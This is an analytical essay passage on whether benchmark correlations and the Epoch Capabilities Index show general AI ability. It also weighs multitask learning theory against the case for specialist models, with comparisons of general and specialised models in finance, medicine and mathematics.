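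Language models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on pairs of benchmarks, the standard tests used in AI research, and found a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports that a single factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, against 40 to 50% in typical human samples. The paper does not call this factor artificial general intelligence, because true AGI would have to show itself in spatial as well as verbal tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

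Not every analysis finds a single factor. The *ADELE technical blog* cites work by Burnell and colleagues, who found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and it attributes such conflicting results partly to tests that cover too few abilities. The study of 156 models qualifies its own result in a similar way, noting that many popular benchmarks may measure the same thing.

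### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, turns this common factor into a single number for each model. Few models have taken all the same tests, so an ordinary average would be misleading. Ho and colleagues instead estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, from the formula

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. A computer searches for the values of C_m, D_b and α_b that best reproduce the known scores. The original paper used 1,324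 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks.

The index now uses 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. These numbers are arbitrary, like the choice of 100 as the average IQ. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of the intervals also depends on modelling assumptions, so a ten-point gain may not represent the same increase in ability everywhere on the scale.

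The index cannot by itself prove that models have one general ability, because its formula assumes that one number describes each model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false and adopt it for simplicity. Better evidence comes from how well the single number fits the data. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explains on average 81% of the variation. It also tracks a measure from outside the index, the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. The single number explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

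The best score has risen steadily. In Epoch AI's table from summer 2026, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) 143, and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) 162. GPT-6 Astra then reached 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, higher than the trend before Astra predicted.

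These figures come from different editions of the index, so small differences between them mean little. Epoch refits old scores whenever it adds data, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in the statistical method. In a later edition charted by Globaia, GPT-4 has only 122 points. The rise since GPT-4 is about 50 points in either edition.

### Shared ability or shared investment?

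Test scores can share a common factor even if no skill helps any other. Suppose that a model's score on every test is R + e, where R depends on the developer's resources and e is specific to the test. If the variance across models is 3 for R and 1 for e, any two tests will have a correlation of 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, about what Epoch AI found. The same correlation would appear if each company sold a collection of unconnected specialists, provided that companies with more money built better ones in every field. Epoch AI also warns that release dates inflate its correlations, since a 2025 model will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test.

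Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the two explanations as possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers fund all of that work because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look similar in both worlds.

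Epoch AI looked for differences using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture as much of the variation as possible. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed, which fits a general ability. The second was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The remaining components were consistent with noise.

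Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence for the contingent world. It thinks developers' heavy spending on training tasks for particular industries may be stronger evidence, because they would have less reason to buy them if general ability were enough. This is still inconclusive, since practice in one industry might also improve performance in others.

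The early language models fit the deep world better. GPT-2 and GPT-3 did well on tests for which nobody had separately trained them, before their developers had begun to collect data for every profession. But web text contains examples of many tasks, and a model could have learned those tasks one by one. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual to see whether the scores still follow the general factor. However, outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. A more direct test is to change the training data in one field and measure the effect on others.

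In the deep world, a developer who trains separate specialists misses improvements that a broad model gets without extra work, which would be a serious disadvantage for any collection of specialists. In the contingent world, there is no such loss, and a broad model's advantages would be mainly practical, such as having only one system to train and maintain. The common factor therefore gives less support than its size suggests to the claim that general intelligence depends on foundation models.

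The benchmark data also come from general-purpose systems. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low index score even if it is very capable in its own field. A general factor among general-purpose systems is weak evidence of how they compare with the best chess program or protein model.

### Reinforcement learning and uneven progress

Even the best general models are not equally good at everything. Lee breaks the index down by field and gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. Ho and colleagues also found that, among earlier models, Claude did better than predicted at fixing software bugs but worse than predicted on a test that uses images.

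Much of the progress since 2024 has also come from reinforcement learning, which Hoffmann's law does not cover. Developers use it to train "reasoning models", which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The method works most easily where a program can check the result, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass a test. Epoch AI reports that growth in the index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly coinciding with the rise of these models. Since September 2024 the best score has grown by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning.

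The Chinese company DeepSeek is a particularly clear example. It released its model V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same pre-trained network, less than a month later. In Epoch AI's table, V3 scores 133 points and R1 scores 140, a gain that would have taken models without reasoning about a year. However, such gains could be mostly confined to mathematics and code, in which case the rise in the index would exaggerate the growth in general ability.

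The usual reply is that the index has kept rising and covers much more than those two fields. In Epoch AI's analysis of components, a test of everyday reasoning and a set of text-based and visual games had about as much weight as the main coding tests, so scores on them rose and fell with scores on the other tests. This makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning has improved only the skills that developers trained directly. It also supports the sufficiency claim, at least if reinforcement learning counts as a present method.

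But at least seven of the twelve benchmarks with the most weight in that analysis test mathematics or programming, and developers can train for popular benchmarks. A test can enter the index only if it yields a definite score, so the index favours checkable work, which also suits reinforcement learning. A lawyer deciding whether to settle a case, or a manager choosing whom to promote, may not learn for years whether the decision was good. The index is a much weaker guide to how well models would do such work.

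## Does training on many domains at once help or harm each of them?

Researchers call it transfer when training on one task makes a model better at another, and negative transfer when it makes the model worse. A broad model has an advantage over separate specialists only if training on many fields produces more transfer than negative transfer. Theorists have argued for both outcomes, but they make different assumptions about how much data each task has and how much the tasks have in common, so their arguments conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

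### What tasks gain from sharing

*The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) studies a learner that has n training examples for each of T tasks. A function h, shared by all the tasks, turns each input into K numbers, called a representation, and a separate predictor for each task turns those numbers into an answer. In a hospital, h might reduce a scan to a few dozen measurements, which one predictor uses to detect tumours and another uses to detect fractures. The learner chooses h and the predictors together to minimise the average error over all n × T examples.

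The main theorem limits the learner's excess error, which is how much worse it does, averaged over the tasks, than the best possible choice of h and predictors. In the typical case, with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess error ≤ A/√(nT) + B/√n + √(8 ln(4/δ)/(nT))

A depends mainly on how rich a set of functions the learner can choose h from, and B on the predictors and the size of the numbers they receive. The first term is the error from learning the representation, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows because examples from every task help. The second term is the error from learning the separate predictors, which only more examples per task can reduce. The third covers the risk of an unlucky sample and is usually tiny. With 100 examples per task, going from one task to 10,000 cuts the first term from A/10 to A/1000 and leaves the second at B/10.

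Maurer and colleagues compare shared learning with learning each task separately in a simple linear case. If the inputs vary in d independent ways and K combinations of these are enough for every task, then with very many tasks the error bound for shared learning is √(K/d) times the bound for separate learning. With d = 1,000 and K = 10, the ratio is 0.1. Because the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples per task, separate learning would need 100 times as many examples of each task to match this reduction. If d is also about 10, the ratio is close to 1 and shared learning isn't worth the extra computing.

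They also give a limit on how accurate separate learners can be. In each task, the learner must decide which side of a flat boundary a point on a 1,000-dimensional sphere lies on. With 100 examples, any separate learner whose method does not favour particular coordinates will, with 95% probability, misclassify at least 28% of new points, compared with 50% for guessing. A learner that has inferred the ten relevant dimensions from other tasks is not subject to this limit if it has many more than ten examples of each task. However, it may need very many tasks to find those dimensions. The number that Maurer and colleagues call safe is far above K²d, which is 100,000 here.

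A second theorem covers new tasks, such as operating a new loom, for which the learner keeps h and trains only a new predictor. The error from learning h now shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, however many examples each old task had, because more examples of old tasks give little information about new ones. For a system that must keep acquiring skills, a thousand varied tasks are therefore more useful than ten tasks with a hundred times as much data each. This assumes that the new tasks come from the same source as the old ones.

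These theorems limit the average error across tasks, so one task can get worse while the others improve. The error is also measured relative to the best shared representation, which may itself be poor. If scans and contracts had nothing useful in common, there might be no set of K numbers that serves both well, and the theorems would still hold. Both main terms of the first bound vanish as n grows, so sharing mostly helps when data is scarce, and a field with unlimited data of its own has little to gain from it.

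### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues use the No Free Lunch theorem to argue both that people are not general and that specialist systems will win. Suppose a clinic asks patients three yes-or-no questions. There are eight possible sets of answers, and each means either "ill" or "healthy". A learner is given the correct labels for six of the sets and must predict the other two. If every way of labelling the eight sets is equally likely, the six known labels carry no information about the other two. Any method will get half of them right on average, even one that predicts "ill" after being given six "healthy" labels.

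David Wolpert proved the general result in 1996, but it gives no reason to prefer specialists. A collection of specialists with an orchestrator is also a learner, so it too averages 50%. Whichever design is better, its advantage must come from some feature of the problems people actually want to solve.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that good performance requires assumptions about the problem. They add that a system with finite energy cannot spread it over infinitely many tasks, because each task's share would fall to zero. This is a good objection to the idea of a machine that masters everything computable. But AGI in the usual sense covers a limited set of related tasks, and effort spent on one can also improve performance on another.

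Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give a more exact form of Chollet's point that real problems are unusually orderly. At most one string of bits in 512 has a description even ten bits shorter than itself, whereas real datasets compress a great deal. A learner that prefers simple explanations can therefore do well in many fields. With probability at least 1 − δ,

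error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

where C is roughly the length in bits of the shortest description of the trained model. If a model compresses to 10,000 bits and has learned from a million examples, its error rate on new cases will, with 95% probability, be at most 6 percentage points higher than in training. The subject of the data does not appear in the formula.

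To test whether such a preference for simplicity carries over between fields, Goldblum and colleagues arranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, as the pixels of images. They then trained convolutional networks, which are designed to recognise pictures, on these images. The networks generalised even though the tables have no spatial pattern, and bounds of this type accounted for most of their accuracy. GPT-3 also favoured simple sequences of numbers, as did untrained language models with random parameters.

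Igel and Toussaint reach a similar conclusion in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* about the version of the theorem that covers searching for the best solution. If all the problems in a set are equally likely, the theorem holds only when shuffling the values of the possible solutions always produces another problem in the set. Sets of practical problems rarely have this property. For example, delivery routes that differ by one turn usually have similar lengths, and shuffling the lengths at random would destroy that pattern.

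However, these results support the claim that one learning method can work in many fields, which is weaker than the claim that one model can. AlphaZero used the same method for every game but trained a separate network for each. Similarly, two companies could use the same network design to train a protein model and a legal model that share no parameters.

### The average trap

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a single model must do worse than a set of specialists, and that the way to AGI is therefore a system of cooperating agents. They call one of their propositions the Average Trap. L_k(θ) is the loss on task k of a model with parameters θ, θ_k is the best setting for that task, and α_k is the task's weight in training. A single model minimises the weighted average of the losses. If the tasks have different best settings, it ends up at a compromise θ*, where its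 loss is approximately

Σ α_k · L_k(θ_k) + Σ (α_k/2) · (θ* − θ_k)ᵀ H_k (θ* − θ_k)

The first sum is the loss that specialists would reach, and the second is the loss added by compromising between tasks. H_k is the curvature of the loss for task k, or how steeply it rises as the parameters move away from that task's best setting.

Suppose a model has one parameter, x, and the losses on two equally important tasks are (x − 1)² and (x + 1)². Separate specialists can reach zero loss on their own tasks, with x = 1 for the first and x = −1 for the second. A single model does best on average at x = 0, where its loss is 1 on each task. If the second loss is instead 4(x + 1)², the best average is at x = −0.6, where the loss on the first task rises to 2.56 and the loss on the second falls to 0.64.

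Now suppose the model also receives an input z, which is 1 for the first task and −1 for the second, and sets x = w · z. With w = 1, it has zero loss on both tasks, so no compromise is needed even though the model still has only one parameter. Language models normally receive this kind of information about the task in the prompt, as GPT-2 does. The specialists in Liao and colleagues' argument also depend on it, because their router chooses a specialist from the input alone. A single model that receives the same input can use the same information.

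Tasks can still conflict if the model is too small. When two tasks rely on the same parameters, a training step that lowers the loss on one may raise it on the other. Larger networks usually have many settings that solve a task about equally well, so some setting is more likely to suit both. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the losses of real networks have flat regions, and reply that the penalty persists wherever the tasks' gradients conflict. But their proof assumes a single best setting for each task, and its approximation is reliable only when those settings are close together. They apply it to extremely diverse tasks, whose best settings would be far apart. The proposition is better read as describing the harm from limited capacity than as showing a barrier for single models in general.

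Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to negative transfer. They expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to do worse on proteins than a specialist, unless it specialises internally, for instance by sending different inputs to different parts of itself. A foundation model could do that, so their argument counts much less against foundation models in general than against models that use all their parameters in the same way for every input.

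### Would specialists need less data?

Liao and colleagues also argue that specialists learn from far fewer examples. To predict the answer for a new input, a learner needs examples of similar inputs, and the number needed to cover all possible inputs grows exponentially with D, the number of input dimensions. They estimate that a single model trained on N examples has an error of about N^(−1/D). If K specialists each train on a share of those examples, and each handles a problem with at most d dimensions, their combined error is about K · N^(−1/d).

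With D = 20, d = 5, K = 10 and ten billion examples, the single model's error is 0.32 and the specialists' is 0.10. Halving the error takes about a million times as much data for the single model and 32 times as much for the specialists.

This comparison assumes useful structure for the specialists but not for the single model. Liao and colleagues derive the single model's rate "in the absence of structural assumptions", so that model has to learn about all D dimensions. They assume that each specialist starts with a map from the full input to the few dimensions that matter for its task, and that the router makes almost no mistakes.

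A single network can learn such structure on its own. The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, but most arrangements of 784 pixels look nothing like a digit. *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Nakada and Imaizumi, 2019) uses three methods to estimate how many independent ways these images vary, with results between 13 and 37. It then proves that the squared error of a suitable network falls as n^(−2β/(2β+d)), where n is the number of training examples, d is this smaller, intrinsic dimension, and β measures how smooth the target function is. The older formula used D, the full number of input dimensions, in place of d. For β = 1 and a million examples, ignoring constants, the older formula gives an error of 0.97 with D = 784, and the new one gives 0.42 with d = 30.

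The intrinsic dimension of several datasets combined is the largest of their individual dimensions, not the sum, which undermines the claim that specialists have an exponential advantage over a single network. One network trained on ten tasks therefore improves at a rate that depends on the same intrinsic dimension as the ten specialists, although adding tasks increases the constant multiplying that rate. The result requires a smooth target function, so it can fail if two tasks demand very different answers to nearly identical inputs, but a router choosing between specialists would also struggle to tell those inputs apart. Nakada and Imaizumi's proof builds its network from small sub-networks, each responsible for one region of the data, so a single network can contain its own specialists.

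Much simpler learners also adapt this way. The nearest-neighbour method stores every example and answers a new question by averaging the answers to the k most similar ones. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proved that how fast the method improves depends only on the intrinsic dimension of the data around the question, so it can do well with a single store of examples wherever that dimension is low.

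Specialised fitting can still help in practice, because training does not always find the network that the theory describes. In *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*, Banerjee and Sarkar (2026) tried to recover a curve that oscillates rapidly near zero and slowly elsewhere from 1,000 noisy points. A network with 16 hidden units, trained on all the points, smoothed away the rapid oscillations. When they instead trained a new, smaller network for each prediction, using only the five nearest points, the median squared error fell from 0.023 to 0.003. They argue that a larger global network would not help, because one flexible enough to follow the oscillations would fit noise everywhere else. The problem is small and artificial, and the local networks all draw on the same data, so they are not much like a fixed set of specialists. But the experiment shows that a single network fitted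 to all the data can fail in the hardest region while looking accurate overall.

A collection of specialists also needs a router, which adds errors of its own. In Liao and colleagues' analysis, the error rate of a neural-network router grows as √(K/R), where K is the number of specialists and R is the number of examples the router has trained on. Ignoring constants, 10,000 examples give an error rate of 10% with 100 specialists and 20% with 400. Liao and colleagues conclude that the best number of specialists lies between too few, which gives too little specialisation, and too many, which makes routing unreliable, but their formula doesn't establish this. If d stays the same, both the specialists' combined error and the routing error rise with K, so total error is lowest with one specialist. The best number can be larger only if dividing the work more finely also lowers d, which they do not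 prove.

They also consider tasks that overlap. If γ is the shared fraction of the relevant dimensions and ε is the target error, the specialists need

K^d · ε^((1 − γ)(D − d))

times as much data as the single model, up to a constant. Liao and colleagues infer that specialists keep an exponential advantage for any γ below 1. That is true as ε approaches zero, but with the numbers used above and a target error of 0.1, specialists need less data only if γ is below two thirds. When the tasks overlap completely, they need 100,000 times as much, because each must learn the same thing from its own tenth of the examples. This is the waste that Maurer and colleagues' shared representation avoids.

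There is better support for the narrower claim that modular networks can learn certain tasks from fewer examples. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang et al., 2024) shows theoretically that on tasks made of separable parts, the number of examples ordinary networks need grows exponentially with the task's dimension, while the number modular networks need does not depend on it. Adding up a row of handwritten digits is one such task, because a module that can read one digit can read them all, however long the row. The benefit depends on the modules matching the structure of the task, as *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal et al., 2026) notes. That structure need not follow the boundaries between fields. For example, a module for reading numbers would be useful in both medicine and tax law, which is a reason to share it between them.

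### What happens when developers change the training data

Experiments can test how much real fields have in common. *To Code, or Not To Code?*, a 2024 paper by Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at the company Cohere, compared language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters trained on different mixtures of text and computer code. Compared with pre-training on text alone, including code raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and on general knowledge by up to 4.2%. These are relative gains, so an 8.2% increase would lift a score of 50 to about 54. The models were small even for 2024, but the result is a clear case of transfer because the tests that improved did not involve programming.

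Training on mathematics has had less consistent effects. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 reasoning-tuned models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other fields. To find out why, they trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other fields, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. Since both groups were trained only on mathematics, the difference must come from the training method. Fine-tuning on one subject is also more likely to harm other abilities than training on many at once, because the model no longer sees the other subjects and can forget them.

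Transfer depends on the amount of data, and the clearest evidence comes from languages. For *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), Tyler Chang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 small models on over 250 languages. For languages with little text, adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped as much as adding up to 33% more text in the language itself, and syntactically similar languages helped most. Languages with plenty of text consistently did worse in a mixture. As the datasets grew, adding other languages harmed both groups, probably because the models ran out of capacity.

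The two theories together would predict this, because sharing helps when a task has few examples, and competition for parameters hurts performance when every task has many examples and the model is small. The largest of these models had 45 million parameters, about a third as many as the smallest GPT-3 model, so the harm may be much less at the scale of current systems. The benefit to languages with little text matters for general intelligence because many jobs, such as operating a new loom, come with very little data.

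### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts combines broad training with some internal specialisation. In an ordinary language model, every parameter takes part in processing each token. In a mixture of experts, some layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few process any given token. A small router turns the token's internal representation, x, into a score s_i for each expert and keeps the k highest. The output of the layer is

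y = Σ g_i · E_i(x), with g_i = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j)

where both sums run over the selected experts and E_i(x) is the output of expert i. If the layer selects two experts and their scores are 2 and 1, they get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Training adjusts the router and the experts together to predict the next token, and nobody assigns a subject to any expert.

Mixtral, a model from Mistral AI, has eight experts in each layer and uses two of them for each token. It therefore uses only about 13 billion of its roughly 47 billion parameters at a time. This design lets developers add capacity, which eases the competition between tasks, without a matching increase in computation per token.

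Liao and colleagues cite the success of models like Mixtral in support of their theory, since it shows that routing to specialised sub-networks improves performance. But all the experts in such a model learn together from the same broad data and share the model's other layers, so the success of these models is equally good evidence for a single foundation model with specialised parts. Liao and colleagues respond that separate agents can do more than experts can, such as working through several steps and using outside tools, but agents don't need to be trained in separate fields to do these things.

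The experts also don't match human fields neatly. When Mistral AI's researchers examined Mixtral's routing in 2024, they found that the router used the experts in almost the same proportions for biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific papers in general. Routing depended more on syntax. For example, the router often sent the word "self" in Python code, or the spaces that indent a program, to the same expert. OLMoE, a model released by the Allen Institute for AI that year, had 64 smaller experts per layer, and some specialised in particular sources, such as computer code and scientific papers. How much experts specialise by subject therefore varies with the design, and a model can benefit from routing even if its experts aren't divided by field.

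Developers can also train experts separately and join them afterwards. The Allen Institute designed FlexOlmo (2025) for organisations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data. Each organisation starts from the same public model and trains a new expert on its own data, while the public part stays fixed. The developers then combine the experts and their routing scores in one mixture without having to train on all the data together. On 31 tests, the combined model scored on average 41% higher, in relative terms, than the public model alone. It also did better than a standard mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of computing.

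FlexOlmo shows that a model can gain competence in several fields without training on all of them at once, but its specialists still depend on a broad model. These experts work together because each was trained alongside the same fixed public model, so every part of the finished system is a foundation model or derives from one.

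## Where have general models overtaken systems built for one field?

Since 2023, general models have outperformed systems built for finance, medicine and mathematics on many tests, sometimes within months of the specialised system's release. Most of those specialised systems were also language models, and the general models were usually much larger. The comparisons therefore show which kind of system did best at the time more clearly than they show whether breadth was the reason.

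### Finance

In 2023 the data company Bloomberg trained a language model for financial work. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023), in *BloombergGPT*, report that it had 50.6 billion parameters and trained on 569 billion tokens. About half of the training data came from financial websites, news and company filings, and the rest from general sources. Bloomberg needed the general text because four decades of archives and a large collection of web pages yielded only 363 billion tokens of financial text. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, the best amount of training data for its computing budget was about 1.1 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the financial text alone was enough for a model of about 18 billion parameters.

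The financial data did help. BloombergGPT scored 43% on ConvFinQA, a test of linked questions about the figures in a financial report, such as how fast profits grew. BLOOM, a general model with more than three times as many parameters, scored 36%. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that Bloomberg announced its model. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares GPT-4's results on the same datasets with those of BloombergGPT and of small models trained for a single test.

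| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging tone towards a particular subject | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering linked questions about accounts (ConvFinQA) | 43 | 76 | 61 |

(The last row gives the percentage of correct answers. The others give F1 scores, on which 100 is perfect.)

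GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on everything except finding names. Financial training does not explain that exception, because GPT-NeoX, a general model with 20 billion parameters, matched BloombergGPT's score of 61. Two of the small models are stronger evidence against general models, because they beat GPT-4 by a wide margin. The one that found names was a conditional random field, a statistical method from 2001. But its skill was very narrow. Its score fell from 83 to 17 when it was trained on general text instead of similar financial documents.

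These results are old. GPT-4 scored 33 points higher than BloombergGPT on ConvFinQA, which requires multi-step calculation. Later reasoning models improved greatly at such work, so BloombergGPT would be very unlikely to match a current general model on these questions. That inference is much weaker for finding names and classifying headlines, where GPT-4 scored lower than much simpler systems.

### Medicine

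Early language models pre-trained on medical papers, such as PubMedBERT and BioGPT, did better on medical tasks than the general models of their day. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) attributes this to the small size and limited computing power of early foundation models, and argues that larger general models no longer need medical pre-training to do well.

The best-known contest took place in 2023. Google had fine-tuned its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions, and the result, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4, given five worked examples, scored 81.4%. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing any of its parameters. Their method, Medprompt, works as follows:

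1. GPT-4 answers a bank of practice questions and writes out its reasoning. The researchers discard every case in which its answer is wrong.
2. For each exam question, a search program finds the five most similar practice questions and adds them to the prompt, together with GPT-4's reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answers the exam question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer counts.

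Written-out reasoning added 3.4 percentage points, and the choice of examples and the repeated answers added 2.2 each. GPT-4 scored 86.9% with its own written reasoning in the prompt, compared with 83.8% with the reasoning clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2. The method is not specific to medicine. On exams in other subjects, including law, accounting and electrical engineering, it raised GPT-4's scores by an average of 7.3 points over a plain prompt, compared with 7.1 on the medical tests.

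With ordinary prompting, GPT-4 scored five points below Med-PaLM 2, so the result that people often cite as a victory for general models depended on Medprompt. Medprompt needs a bank of medical exam questions with known answers, which means some of the specialisation moved from the model's parameters into its prompt. Med-PaLM 2 also began as a general model, so the comparison was between two ways of specialising a foundation model.

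By 2026, general models were ahead of medical models on broad tests of medical questions. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tests 38 models on a benchmark designed to exclude cases they might have seen in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 39.2%, while the best medical model, Baichuan-M3, scored 25.6%. Google's 27-billion-parameter medical model, MedGemma, scored 5.9%, but the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash did little better, at 6.4%.

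The evidence conflicts for the tools that doctors use. OpenEvidence is a language model trained on medical literature, and its maker estimates that 40% of physicians use it. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed both OpenEvidence and a rival clinical tool. The general models did better on two public benchmarks, where a panel of AI models judged the answers, and on 100 real questions from physicians, where three doctors rated each answer without knowing its source. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging that the general models had trained on the benchmark answers and that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest, but Oermann stands by the study.

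Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, again without knowing which system had written each answer. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, sources, completeness and ease of checking.

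However, OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. Feng and colleagues, who are not affiliated with the company, checked for bias in several ways. OpenEvidence still led among physicians who had no account with it, and on questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark, though by a smaller margin.

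The source of the questions may explain much of the disagreement. Oermann's group took its real questions from a ChatGPT service for institutions, while most of those in the other study came from OpenEvidence's own users. Each study therefore used questions that doctors had chosen to ask one of the systems being compared. Adam Rodman, a physician whom Spichak interviewed, uses OpenEvidence for simple facts such as drug doses, and a foundation model for second opinions on difficult cases. If many doctors do the same, both studies could be right about their own questions. The AI-judged part of Oermann's study deserves less weight because Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers when they asked it to judge. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

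Specialised systems are still clearly ahead at linking phrases in medical text to entries in a standard vocabulary. Hospitals and researchers need this so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" get the same code. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) finds that general models do this less accurately than systems trained for the task, and often invent entries. Three years earlier, GPT-4 had also done poorly at a similar task, finding names in financial agreements.

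### Mathematics

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. A pre-trained language model proposed steps, a search procedure derived from AlphaZero explored them, and the system trained further on each proof that passed the check. In AlphaGeometry 2, which handled geometry, a language model suggested points and lines to add to the diagram, and a rule-based program worked out what followed from them.

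According to Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds, but AlphaProof took up to three days on some of the others, and people first had to translate the problems into formal language.

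A year later, general reasoning models did better without any of this machinery. An advanced version of Google's Gemini read the 2025 problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the contest's time limit. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, which the contest's graders confirmed as a gold-medal result. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model, whose proofs were graded by former medallists. The general models had therefore passed the specialised systems of 2024, but Harmonic announced that same month that its specialised system Aristotle, built to produce formal proofs, had also solved five of the six problems.

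The Olympiad is no longer a demanding test for the best models. The hardest problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, Tier 4, are at research level. When Epoch AI launched that tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the Chinese outlet QbitAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, although Epoch AI holds some back.

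Models have since been applied to unsolved questions. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with formal proofs in Lean. It warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Outsiders cannot tell how good the model is at anything besides mathematics until they can use it.

### Abstract puzzles

Each puzzle in Chollet's ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses harder rules of the same type. In *Less is More* (October 2025), Jolicoeur-Martineau presented the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters that she trained only on puzzles. The smallest GPT-3 model was about 18 times as large.

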